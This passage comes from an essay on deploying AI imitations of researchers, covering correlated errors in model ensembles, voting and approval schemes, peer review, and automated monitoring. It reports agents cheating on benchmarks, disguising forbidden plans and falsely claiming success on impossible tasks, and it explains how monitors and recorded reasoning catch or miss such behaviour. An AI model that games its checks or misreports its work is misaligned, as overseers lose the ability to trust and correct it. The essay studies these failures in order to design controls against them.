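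Zach Barnett proposes a related test of whether one should have expected the experts to reach the same conclusion. If their agreement was certain in advance, their shared opinion is no stronger evidence than one expert's opinion. A deployer can apply this test by using the first imitation's answer to predict the second's before reading the second.

Without such evidence, the deployer has to pick a default. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice may treat experts as independent until there is reason not to. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field are so often influenced by the same third parties. Not assuming independence is the safer default for imitations, which may also share a base model.

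### Independent programmers who made the same mistakes

Software engineers have tested the independence assumption on real people. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a voter takes the majority output. The method's promised reliability depends on the versions failing independently, as it does for an ensemble of imitations.

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug, and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their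 outputs with those of a trusted version.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California failed 936 times, and they shared 325 failures, compared with about two expected by chance.

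Some of the shared mistakes are easy to understand. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as zero. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. The students also gave Knight and Leveson surprisingly similar answers about which parts had been hardest.

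Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had made inaccurate statements about it. The original paper covers one small application and concludes only that voting may be less reliable than the theory predicts.

These failures came from 27 separate people, so perfect imitations of all of them would have reproduced every shared mistake.

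*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. It combined five such systems with 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, where about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. In 121 of the 210 pairs where both programs failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs used the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle containing them.

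Voting still helped, but much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. A single program failed on an average of 387 inputs, and a vote of three failed on 131. With independent failures, a vote of three would have failed on about 0.3. About a third of an average program's failures therefore behaved as if they were shared. That is worse than the one fifth in the earlier calculation, though it comes from a single specification.

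### Correlated errors across language models

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for shared errors on a much wider set of tasks, using the public results of several hundred models on multiple-choice questions. In one dataset of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture matched more often. More accurate models also matched more often, even when they came from different companies.

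It can be hard to guess from public information how much two models' errors overlap. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how overlapping failures affect the reliability of a vote. They had 12 models write programs for 224 problems in five languages. Voting among three programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.90, 43% of the gain that independent failures would have produced. When all three programs came from the same model, the figure was only 27%. Voting among five programs did no better on this measure than voting among three.

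They also tried prompting for step-by-step reasoning and for an unconventional solution, but neither made much difference to which tests the programs failed. This is discouraging for a deployer who plans to use three persona prompts on one base model. However, a description of a person is a much richer prompt than a request for originality, so it might have a larger effect.

Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures. This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, but the two teams measured different things. Kim and colleagues counted matching wrong answers on multiple-choice questions, while Nogueira and colleagues counted how often programs failed the same software test, adjusting for each program's overall failure rate. A deployer therefore can't assume that a better base model will make an ensemble more or less diverse.

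A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single voter. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time and so outvoted the models that were right.

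The gap between models and people is widest in a study of forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026). The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. If n equally accurate forecasters have errors with correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. At a correlation of 0.77, three forecasters are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more would not raise that above 1.3. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1, and a large crowd of them to about five.

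That comparison uses models that developers have since replaced, but newer ones have the same problem. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of 330 mathematics problems, compared with the little over 2% predicted from correlations between pairs of models. The exact ratio between the two figures is uncertain because the estimate rests on only 17 problems and comes from a single author at a company.

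A deployer can't work out how often a whole group fails from the correlations between pairs of members. Suppose three members each fail on half of a set of hard problems, and no two members' failures are correlated. This can happen if nobody fails on a quarter of the problems and exactly two members fail on each of the rest. All three then never fail together, but a majority fails on three quarters of the problems. It can also happen if all three fail on a quarter of the problems and exactly one member fails on each of the rest, in which case a majority fails on only a quarter. The deployer therefore has to count how often the members fail in the combination that would defeat its own rule, such as a majority failing when the rule is a majority vote.

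### Whether the imitations differ where the people differ

None of those experiments involved imitations of people. Good imitations of three independent people might be much more independent than three ordinary models, provided each draws on its own person. That independence disappears if the imitations fall back on the base model whenever they don't know what the person would do.

Suppose two researchers each miss 10% of the flaws in a set of experiments, independently, so both miss the same flaw 1% of the time. Their imitations act as the researchers would on half of the flaws and give the base model's answer on the other half. The base model also misses 10%. Each imitation is then as accurate as its researcher, but the two imitations both miss the same flaw 5.5% of the time.

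The best evidence on real individuals comes from surveys. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, recorded two-hour interviews with 1,052 American adults and also gave them questionnaires and economic games. A revised version of the study gives this material to Claude Opus 5.5 and asks it to answer other questions as each person would. Given both interviews and questionnaires, the model matched 72.8% of people's answers to a general social survey. People matched 79.5% of their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later.

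Giving everybody the most common answer would already match 59.3%, so those numbers are less close than they look. The imitations covered about two thirds of the distance from that baseline to people's own consistency. They also varied less than the people did, although the extra material removed a little over half of this shortfall. In the economic games, which paid real money, the interviews and questionnaires did no better than a short demographic description. Deciding whether to run one more control experiment may be more like a choice in a game than an opinion about politics, so a deployer shouldn't rely on the survey result alone.

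In a harder test, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*) built imitations from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the imitations scored 0.748. The same model scored 0.746 with only demographic facts and 0.734 with no information about the person. Random answers scored 0.629.

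For each outcome, they also correlated people's scores with their imitations' scores, and the average correlation was 0.20. This figure is more useful for building an ensemble because it rises only if the imitations differ from one another in the same way the people do. A high match between each person and their own imitation across many questions can come largely from answers that most people share. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) similarly warns that imitations can match a population's summary figures without varying where its individuals vary.

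All of these people were members of the public answering surveys. A researcher's working record is much longer than a two-hour interview and closer to the task, so an imitation trained on that record may be more individual. On present evidence, though, a deployer who prompts one base model with three researchers' papers should expect three imitations that differ in style but otherwise behave mostly like the base model.

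### A test with planted problems

The deployer can measure independence before relying on it. The test below takes a few weeks and needs some help from the imitated people.

1. Prepare about 200 pieces of work with a known flaw, such as a data leak, a wrong control or a conclusion that the data don't support. Mix in sound work, so that an imitation can't succeed by objecting to everything. The flaws should be new, and hard enough that each member misses between 10% and 30% of them. People from outside the profession should choose some, since insiders may not think of the flaws that their whole field overlooks.
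2. Give every piece to each imitation separately and ask for a written review. Multiple-choice questions can hide shared failures. In Chen's study, all the models failed on 12.7% of a set of graduate-level science questions when they had to write the answers themselves.
3. Count the joint misses for each pair and compare them with chance. If two members miss F₁ and F₂ of T flaws, chance gives F₁ × F₂/T joint misses.
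4. Apply the actual voting rule and count how often it fails.
5. Build each imitation on several base models and repeat the test.
6. Ask the imitated people to review some of the same work.

For the third step, suppose one imitation misses 40 of the 200 flaws and another misses 30. If they failed independently, the expected number of joint misses would be six, with a standard deviation of about two by the formula Nogueira and colleagues use. If the deployer finds 18 joint misses, the two clearly do not fail independently. Some of the excess may come from flaws that are harder for everyone to find. The cause affects the choice of remedy, but the vote fails as a control in either case.

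When both members give a wrong diagnosis, it also helps to know whether they give the same one. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes a way to correct for wrong answers that anyone would be likely to give. The method takes several answers from each model, counts how often a pair gives the same wrong answer, and compares this with how often the wrong answers of all the other models match on that question. A pair that matches more often than the rest probably has something in common that the other models don't share.

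The fourth step shows how much the ensemble improves on a single member. Suppose each of three members catches 80% of the flaws. If they failed independently, a majority vote would catch 89.6%. If the vote actually catches 84%, it has added 4 percentage points, or 42% of the 9.6 points that independent members would have added. The deployer should plan with the 84% figure.

The fifth step separates the influence of the people from that of the models. Three people and three base models give nine imitations. Among these, nine pairs share only a model and nine share only a person. If the pairs that share a model have many more joint misses than the pairs that share a person, the misses depend more on the model than on the person. Putting each person on a different base model would then help more than adding a fourth person to the same model. The members should still be of similar quality, since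 the study of Colombian law shows how weaker members can outvote a strong one.

The comparison with the real researchers is the most time-consuming step, since fifty reviews at 15 minutes each take a researcher about a day and a half. The deployer can use these reviews to check whether the imitations have kept the differences between the people. If two researchers disagree about 12 of the 50 pieces and their imitations disagree about only three, the imitations have lost most of the diversity that the deployer wanted.

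The deployer must rerun the test after any change to a base model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends this for groups of models in software security. It treats having different vendors as weak evidence of independence, because vendors train on overlapping public text and sometimes start from the same base. It also notes that every member judges the work against a specification that none of them wrote. In research, a badly worded question can therefore mislead the whole ensemble. The deployer can have two people write the question separately and check whether the ensemble's answers differ between the two versions.

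No practical test can confirm the very low failure rates in the table. To confirm even 0.03%, the deployer would need about 10,000 realistic problems without a single failed vote. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the failure rates that life-critical software requires. Testing on harder problems only partly solves this, since the overlap there may differ from the overlap in rare failures. Nogueira and colleagues found that failures coincided even more on unusual inputs, such as the largest or smallest permitted values, which suggests that a deployer should expect more overlap in rare failures.

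### Signs of false diversity

Different wording is the most misleading sign that imitations fail independently. Nogueira and colleagues found that programs from different models looked less alike than programs from the same model, but most of the difference was superficial, and the programs still failed on the same tests. Three imitations can likewise write in three recognisable styles and still recommend the same faulty experiment.

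Random variation can also make errors look more independent than they are. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates. The random variation in their answers from run to run was almost perfectly independent between models. But two models' average errors on the same question had a correlation of 0.83, or 0.60 to 0.69 by methods less sensitive to extreme questions, and models from the same family were no more alike than others. On one set of questions, averaging 15 models did not reduce this bias, though it would have cut it almost fourfold if the models' errors had been independent.

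Three imitations that give different estimates may still be making the same mistake and differ only because their answers vary from run to run. To check, the deployer can run each imitation ten times and compare the averages. If one imitation's answers differ from each other as much as they differ from the other imitations' answers, the three may not be giving independent estimates.

It is also suspicious when the imitations all agree on a question that divides the real profession. If half of all statisticians would object to an analysis and three imitated statisticians from different schools all approve it, the most likely explanation is that they are giving the base model's answer. If all three change their answers in the same week, somebody has probably updated a component they share.

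### Ensembles judged against the six functions

An ensemble is most useful for detecting failures, because disagreement among its members is an easy way to spot answers that need checking. Shared failures produce no disagreement. When a fifth of failures are shared, about nine in ten failed votes are unanimous, and a reviewer who reads only disputed answers will miss them. Reviewers should therefore spend part of their time on undisputed answers.

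The deployer can use the joint-error test to choose imitations that catch errors the others miss, which employers can rarely do when they put together a committee. The three most accurate imitations may make a worse ensemble than two of them and a slightly less accurate third that misses different errors.

Explanations are better if each member writes down its reasons before hearing from the others. A reviewer can then notice when three members reach the same conclusion by arguments that contradict each other, which would not be visible in a single report.

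An ensemble does not deter its members from careless work. A scientist on a human committee may prepare carefully because a colleague could embarrass her, but an imitation has no reputation to protect from the other members. If the imitated people all cut corners when nobody holds them to account, their imitations may cut the same corners.

Removing a single faulty member is easy, but when the fault lies in a base model, the deployer has to stop every member built on that model at once. To keep working, the deployer needs a tested imitation on a different base model in reserve.

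Combining imitations provides no redress and can make redress harder to get. After a bad decision by two votes to one, the developer of each imitation in the majority can argue that its imitation's vote alone would not have changed the outcome.

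## Checking and monitoring the work

The members of an ensemble can all agree on a wrong answer, and a reset imitation can make the same mistake every day, so someone other than the author has to check the work. How much checking helps depends on the kind of work. A program can check a formal proof in seconds, but two experts can spend a day on the same essay about AI risk and disagree about whether it makes any progress.

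### What people can check, and how

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" research, people judge the work by a score, such as how accurately a model predicts text. In normal science, they run experiments, argue about what the results mean and test their interpretations with more experiments. In conceptual research, which includes philosophy and futurism, they can only think and argue, and no later result settles the question. He thinks people have a fairly strong record of evaluating normal science but a weak one with conceptual research, where disagreements persist. Mathematics is among the easier fields to evaluate because people usually agree on whether a proof is correct.

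Most projects mix these kinds of work. Suppose an imitation is asked to find out whether a new training method makes language models more honest. It writes code that a test suite can check and runs an experiment that a colleague can repeat. It then concludes that the method will also work on much larger models, a claim nobody can test yet. The deployer should split the imitation's report into separate claims and check each one by the strictest method available.

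*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains how a claim like the one about larger models can pass review even if it is wrong. The paper calls a task fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. Few people could define what makes something a picture of a bus, but everyone recognises one. Other fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise because human judgement about them is systematically flawed. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted that light travels through an invisible ether, until experiments and a new theory forced them to abandon the idea. Most sciences recover from such errors because later work exposes them, but a false verdict that an AI system is safe may lead somebody to deploy it before anyone finds the mistake.

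Bowkis and colleagues expect research errors by AI systems to be harder to spot than human ones. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI systems also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of the test to the model it is testing.

A faithful imitation would avoid part of this problem. If a developer trains a model only to predict what a researcher did, the training doesn't reward it for pleasing reviewers, and its mistakes should be ones that the researcher's colleagues know how to find. An imitation made by prompting a model has neither advantage, since developers usually train the underlying model on human approval.

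Errors can also arise when people combine sound results. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a system is safe but all depend on the same unrecognised assumption. Suppose each paper would certainly be reassuring if the system were safe, and would be reassuring a third of the time if it were not. If the papers were independent, together they would multiply the odds of safety by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the assumption is false, in which case all ten papers would be reassuring whether or not the system was safe. The ten papers then multiply the odds by only about 10. Ten more papers with the same assumption would add almost nothing, so a reviewer should ask what the papers have in common before counting them.

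### A procedure for each kind of work

| Work | Who checks | What they see | How much they check | What stops the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A proof-checking program, and a mathematician who reads the theorem | The whole proof, with the theorem next to the claim in plain words | Everything | A failed step, an added assumption, or a theorem that doesn't match the claim |
| Benchmark score | A separate program that the imitation can't alter | The code or trained model, and tests the imitation has never had access to | Every submission | A gain that disappears on the hidden tests, or code that uses test data |
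| Repeatable experiment | A person or a different system | Data, code, and a plan written before the results | A random sample, plus every result that later work relies on | A result that doesn't repeat, or too many bad results in the sample |
| Conceptual argument | At least two experts with different views | The argument, without the author's name or the other expert's verdict | Everything that could affect a decision | A serious objection that nobody has answered |

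A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so people can concentrate on the theorem's statement. An imitation might prove that every system that passes a certain audit is safe, but define the audit so that no system could pass it. The proof would be valid but useless, because the theorem would not apply to any system. A mathematician can guard against this by finding at least one example that meets the theorem's conditions.

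The deployer has to decide how many experiments to repeat. If one result in 50 is bad, a random sample needs about 150 results to have a 95% chance of including a bad one. If the checker recognises only 80% of bad results, the sample needs about 190 to have the same chance of catching one. The deployer should also decide in advance how many bad results would stop the work. If it accepts a rate of one bad result in 200, three or more in a sample of 100 would occur by chance only about 1.4% of the time, which is a good reason to stop and investigate.

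The checker should ignore the imitation's statement that the work is finished. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Repeating an experiment exposes false claims of this sort but not a badly chosen control, because the repeat uses the same control.

Conceptual arguments take experts the longest to check. Bowkis and colleagues suggest requiring the system to point out its important decisions, so that an expert could start with the alternative explanations it rejected and the evidence it left out. Another option is to divide the argument into smaller questions, but this works only if they are easier to judge. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could evaluate a new piece of string theory, however finely it was divided.

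Any of these procedures can fail if there is too much work to check. If an imitation writes 40 reports a week and each takes three hours to read carefully, reading them all takes three full-time readers. Bowkis and colleagues propose that an agent periodically condense a large body of research into a few new pieces. The developer would score these by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them alone. Until somebody shows that this works, the deployer can run the imitation more slowly.

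### How many errors expert reviewers find

Several medical journals have tested their reviewers by planting errors in papers. Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on two of the weaknesses on average. According to the abstract in the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997), none of them commented on more than five.

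Reviewers who had to sign their reports found about as many weaknesses as reviewers who stayed anonymous. Signing makes reviewers answerable to the author, so in this case more accountability did not improve detection. This result slightly strengthens the case for replacing a human reviewer with a checker that has no reputation.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports similar results from a larger trial at the *BMJ*. The 607 reviewers received papers with nine major errors each, and found an average of 2.58 in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They were best at noticing biased randomisation, where the method of assigning patients to treatments favours one group. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper noticed this error, compared with less than 40% of those who did not.

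*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), the trial's original report, states that reviewers who had attended a one-day workshop or worked through a teaching package found about three of the nine errors in the second paper on average, while untrained reviewers found 2.13. Six months later, the difference was no longer statistically significant. A Cochrane review of ten studies likewise concludes that training may slightly improve error detection.

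These figures may understate how many errors reviewers can find because, as Schroter and colleagues point out, some may have stopped looking once they had found enough to reject the paper. Even among the untrained reviewers, 76% recommended rejecting the second paper. But a paper with nine major errors gives a reviewer nine chances to notice a problem, and an imitation's report may contain only one error. A typical *BMJ* reviewer would have found a given error in the first paper about 29% of the time.

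In the earlier example, reviewers had to catch seven out of eight bad outputs to make up for the imitation's lack of fear of consequences. If each reviewer catches 29% of bad outputs, that would take seven reviewers working independently. If the imitation did ten times as much work, reviewers would need to catch 79 out of 80, which would take 13 of them. These numbers are optimistic because some errors are hard for every reviewer to catch.

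More specific instructions might help reviewers. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (2019) found that trained junior researchers with an online checking tool detected inadequate reporting of clinical trials more accurately than journals' usual process did. It is easier to check whether a paper reports its method of randomisation than whether its conclusion follows, so a deployer should expect less improvement on conceptual work.

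### Requiring several approvals

A deployer can make up for weak reviewers by requiring several approvals. The deployer sends the imitation's output to n checkers, which work separately, and uses it only if at least t approve. The checkers can be people, programs or other models. A checker that reaches no decision counts as not approving.

If each of n checkers independently approves a bad output with probability m, the chance that at least t of them approve it is the sum, for i from t to n, of C(n, i) × mⁱ × (1 − m)ⁿ⁻ⁱ. Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i checkers from n. Replacing m with the approval rate for good outputs gives the chance that a good output passes. The table assumes that each checker approves 20% of bad outputs and 95% of good ones.

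| Approvals required | Bad outputs that pass | Good outputs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 of 2 | 4% | 10% |
| 2 of 3 | 10% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.8% | 14% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 2% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 23% |

Requiring four approvals out of five is better than requiring three out of three on both counts, but takes two more checks. The right choice depends on how much time each kind of mistake wastes. Suppose one output in 50 is bad, each check takes half an hour, and blocking a good output wastes five hours. If passing a bad output wastes 200 hours, a single checker takes the least total time of the schemes in the table, about 1.5 hours per output. If it wastes 2,000 hours, requiring three out of three approvals takes the least time, and at 20,000 hours, requiring five out of five does.

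The deployer should measure both approval rates by giving the checkers a mix of good outputs and outputs with planted errors. The checkers also need to fail independently of each other and of the author, because no choice of n and t will stop an output that fools them all.

An author that can keep resubmitting slightly different versions will eventually get a bad one approved. A simple limit is to allow one revision, then send the output and all earlier verdicts to a person.

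### Research that a score can judge

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), studied research in which success was defined by scores. They worked in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which develops Claude. Their automated researchers were agents built on Claude Opus 4.8, not imitations of particular people. Each agent tried to reduce one of ten faults in a small language model, such as agreeing with users who are wrong or obeying instructions hidden in a document.

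Chen and colleagues checked the work in stages:

1. Before it had any results, the agent wrote a short paper describing its method. The system froze the paper so that the agent could not change the explanation later.
2. One monitor, also based on Claude Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers. Another compared the code with the paper. Any later edit to the code needed new approval.
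3. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. The agent knew their names but never had access to the test questions.
4. The program combined the scores so that a method that failed to improve even one benchmark got zero overall. It also rejected methods that significantly harmed the model's general abilities.
5. Chen and colleagues tested the leading methods on another benchmark, which they had never mentioned to the agents and whose data the operating system kept out of reach.
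6. After each run, a further monitor searched the full record for cheating.

The agents' best method for each of the ten faults beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Experienced human researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the faults, and on all seven the agents' best method also outscored the best human idea. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not revise their ideas and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored methods.

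Choosing the best of many scores exaggerates how good the winner is. On a benchmark of 200 questions, the score of a model that truly gets 70% right has a standard error of about three points. If 150 methods were equally good and their errors were independent, the top scorer would appear eight or nine points better than it was. If every method faced the same questions, the errors would be partly correlated and the exaggeration would be smaller. A fresh test of the winner removes the exaggeration, so the deployer needs at least one test that nobody has used to choose a method.

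The monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 cases, the agent had scored the same model again in the hope of a luckier result. In the other cases, it had copied the benchmarks' format or disguised a forbidden plan. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its fault, and none became a reported method. The monitors may have missed other cheating, and Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

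The check for damage to general abilities was fairly weak. Scores for following instructions fell with all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. All ten passed because the test was too small to reliably distinguish a drop of that size from chance. A deployer should work out the smallest harm a test can detect before treating a pass as evidence that no harm occurred.

Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because fixes for them can be tested against a benchmark instead of judged by a fallible person. But people still chose the benchmarks, and it is unclear whether a better score means a safer system in real use. A deployer can use a program to find which of an imitation's methods scores best, but can't use that score to establish whether the benchmark measures the right thing.

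### Research that experts have to judge

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested work that has no such score. The study used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when tables of data have changed from those a model expects. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing time for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

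Both papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, although the agents had done all of the engineering. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce every result. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data. A deployer who only repeated the experiments would probably have accepted both papers.

The failures were in research judgement. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried several signals inside a model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap". A reviewer could have found both problems by comparing each agent's original plan with its choices, which is a reason to have the imitation write down its plan before it starts.

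The agents also received reviews from other AI systems, including one that saw only the finished paper. That reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But it listed the serious objections among many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. The agents also gave too much weight to one lenient outside reviewer that had recommended accepting early drafts.

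The agents therefore had good criticism, but nothing forced them to act on it. A deployer can require each reviewer to state separately whether any objection is fatal. If one is, the work should go to a person who can cancel or redirect the project, instead of back to the author to add more caveats.

Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the AI reviewer recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper, because both papers it reviewed were bad. To find out, a deployer has to give the reviewer some good papers too.

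Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had similar problems, so it is less likely that one model or its tools caused them. Ordinary conference review is also imprecise. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Still, scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 are far from the borderline.

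This test suits an imitation particularly well because the imitated person has often worked for months on a question that she has not yet published. A deployer can give the question to her imitation and ask her to grade the answer. She can judge both whether the work is good and whether she would have made the same choices. To reduce bias, the deployer can mix in her colleagues' answers to the same question, remove the names and have someone edit all the answers into a common style.

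### Judging the process behind the work

When experts can't reliably judge a piece of work, they can still examine how it was produced. Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused evaluation from process-focused evaluation. People routinely combine the two. For example, a reader trusts a difficult textbook partly because of what it says and partly because she knows how its authors work. There is often good evidence that a human colleague is trying to do good research, but Carlsmith notes that such evidence may be harder to get for an AI system.

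Carlsmith considers imitation as a possible shortcut, using the example of an AI system trained on the output of Bob, a top alignment researcher. If the system reliably behaved like Bob even on questions where nobody could judge the answers, people could trust it there about as much as they trust Bob. He thinks it is a very open question whether this would work, but that experiments on the system's behaviour could help answer it.

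Those experiments have to use questions on which someone can compare the imitation with Bob. A deployer could compare 200 choices that Bob and the imitation made about experiments, find close agreement and still not know whether the imitation would match Bob's judgement about an unfamiliar risk. Experts also disagree about which alignment research is good, so some would distrust the real Bob's conceptual work, and even an exact imitation would not resolve that disagreement.

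Reviewers can also examine the process by reading the imitation's recorded reasoning. Many language models write out intermediate steps before answering, and an imitation trained on a researcher's spoken commentary might do something similar. These steps can contain information that the finished work leaves out. In the study by Chen and colleagues, one agent's record contained a plan to describe its training data as generic, although the data copied a benchmark's format. Someone who read only the description could have missed this.

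Recorded reasoning is incomplete evidence, however. An imitation's commentary is a prediction of what the researcher would say, and people often give reasons other than the ones that moved them. A model's written steps can also omit whatever determined its answer. How much those steps reveal may change from one model to the next. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its newest model had become harder to monitor.

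A deployer can measure how much the imitation's recorded reasoning helps a monitor find faults. The monitor checks 100 pieces of work with planted faults, first without the reasoning and then with it, as well as sound work to count false alarms. The deployer should introduce the faults while the imitation works, for example through a misleading instruction, because an error added to the finished report would leave no trace in the reasoning. If the monitor catches 60 faults without the reasoning and 75 with it, the reasoning has helped it catch 15 more. The deployer should repeat the test whenever the underlying model changes. If the gain falls to two, the deployer needs more checks on the finished work.

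### Why most alarms can be false

An automated monitor can read everything an imitation produces, which few groups of people could do, but its alarms are easy to misinterpret when bad work is rare. If one output in 1,000 is bad, and a monitor catches 80% of bad outputs and raises a false alarm on 1% of good ones, only about 7% of its alarms will be for bad outputs.

Out of 100,000 outputs, 100 are bad. The monitor flags 80 of them and misses the other 20. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 good outputs, so only 80 of its 1,079 alarms, or about 7%, are correct.

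A monitor like this still saves reviewers time. If a person needs half an hour to examine an output and always judges it correctly, finding one bad output by reading at random takes about 500 hours. Finding one by reading only the outputs that the monitor flags takes about seven. But reviewers may get used to false alarms and stop reading carefully. If they wrongly dismiss half of the correct alarms, the deployer catches 40% of bad outputs instead of 80%.

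Reducing false alarms helps more here than catching more bad outputs. If the monitor caught every bad output but flagged 1% of good ones, only 9% of its alarms would be correct. If it caught 80% of bad outputs and flagged 0.1% of good ones, 44% would be correct. The deployer could instead pass every alarm to a second monitor that fails independently of the first. If each monitor caught 80% of bad outputs and flagged 1% of good ones, about 86% of the alarms raised by both would be correct, but together they would catch only 64% of bad outputs.

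The right design depends on how common bad work is. With the same monitor, if one output in 50 is bad, about 62% of alarms are correct. A deployer can estimate how often work is bad by having people examine a random sample of outputs. The sample has to include outputs that raised no alarm, because flagged work alone doesn't show how much bad work goes unflagged. This review also catches some of the bad work that the monitor misses.

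### What checking restores of accountability

Checking contributes most to detection, but how much it contributes depends on the type of work. A program can find nearly every invalid step in a formal proof. Hidden tests can expose many false gains on a benchmark. The deployer depends on human readers to check a conceptual argument, and the *BMJ* reviewers missed about seven in ten of the major errors in ordinary clinical papers.

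Checking can also replace part of deterrence by stopping more bad work before anyone uses it. The deployer should count only the errors that checkers catch. That share may reach seven out of eight for code and benchmark results, but the peer-review studies give no evidence that one or two readers could catch that share in conceptual work.

An imitation explains its work better when it has to state its plan in advance and identify its main decisions, because a reviewer can compare both with the record. The deployer can also use the results of checks to select an imitation based on its own performance. The deployer should record results separately for each kind of work, since the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were good at engineering but poor at judging research.

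A failed check leads to removal only if somebody has the authority to stop the imitation, regardless of deadlines. Human sign-off can provide that authority. Records of who checked which version help to trace the results that depend on an error, but the deployer still has to correct those results and pay for any harm.

Ordinary peer review does not count as a compensating control, because a human researcher's paper would have gone through it as well. The deployer can count only additional checks, such as repeating experiments whose results a journal would have accepted without replication.

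## Restricting what the imitation can read

The fourth control limits which messages and documents reach the imitation, so it acts before the imitation writes an answer, while votes and checks act afterward. A deployer needs it because, as Paul Christiano pointed out, whatever makes a person behave badly will do the same to a competent imitation of that person. His voting scheme protects against occasional random failures, but it doesn't help when every copy reads the same corrupting argument, because all of them will be corrupted.

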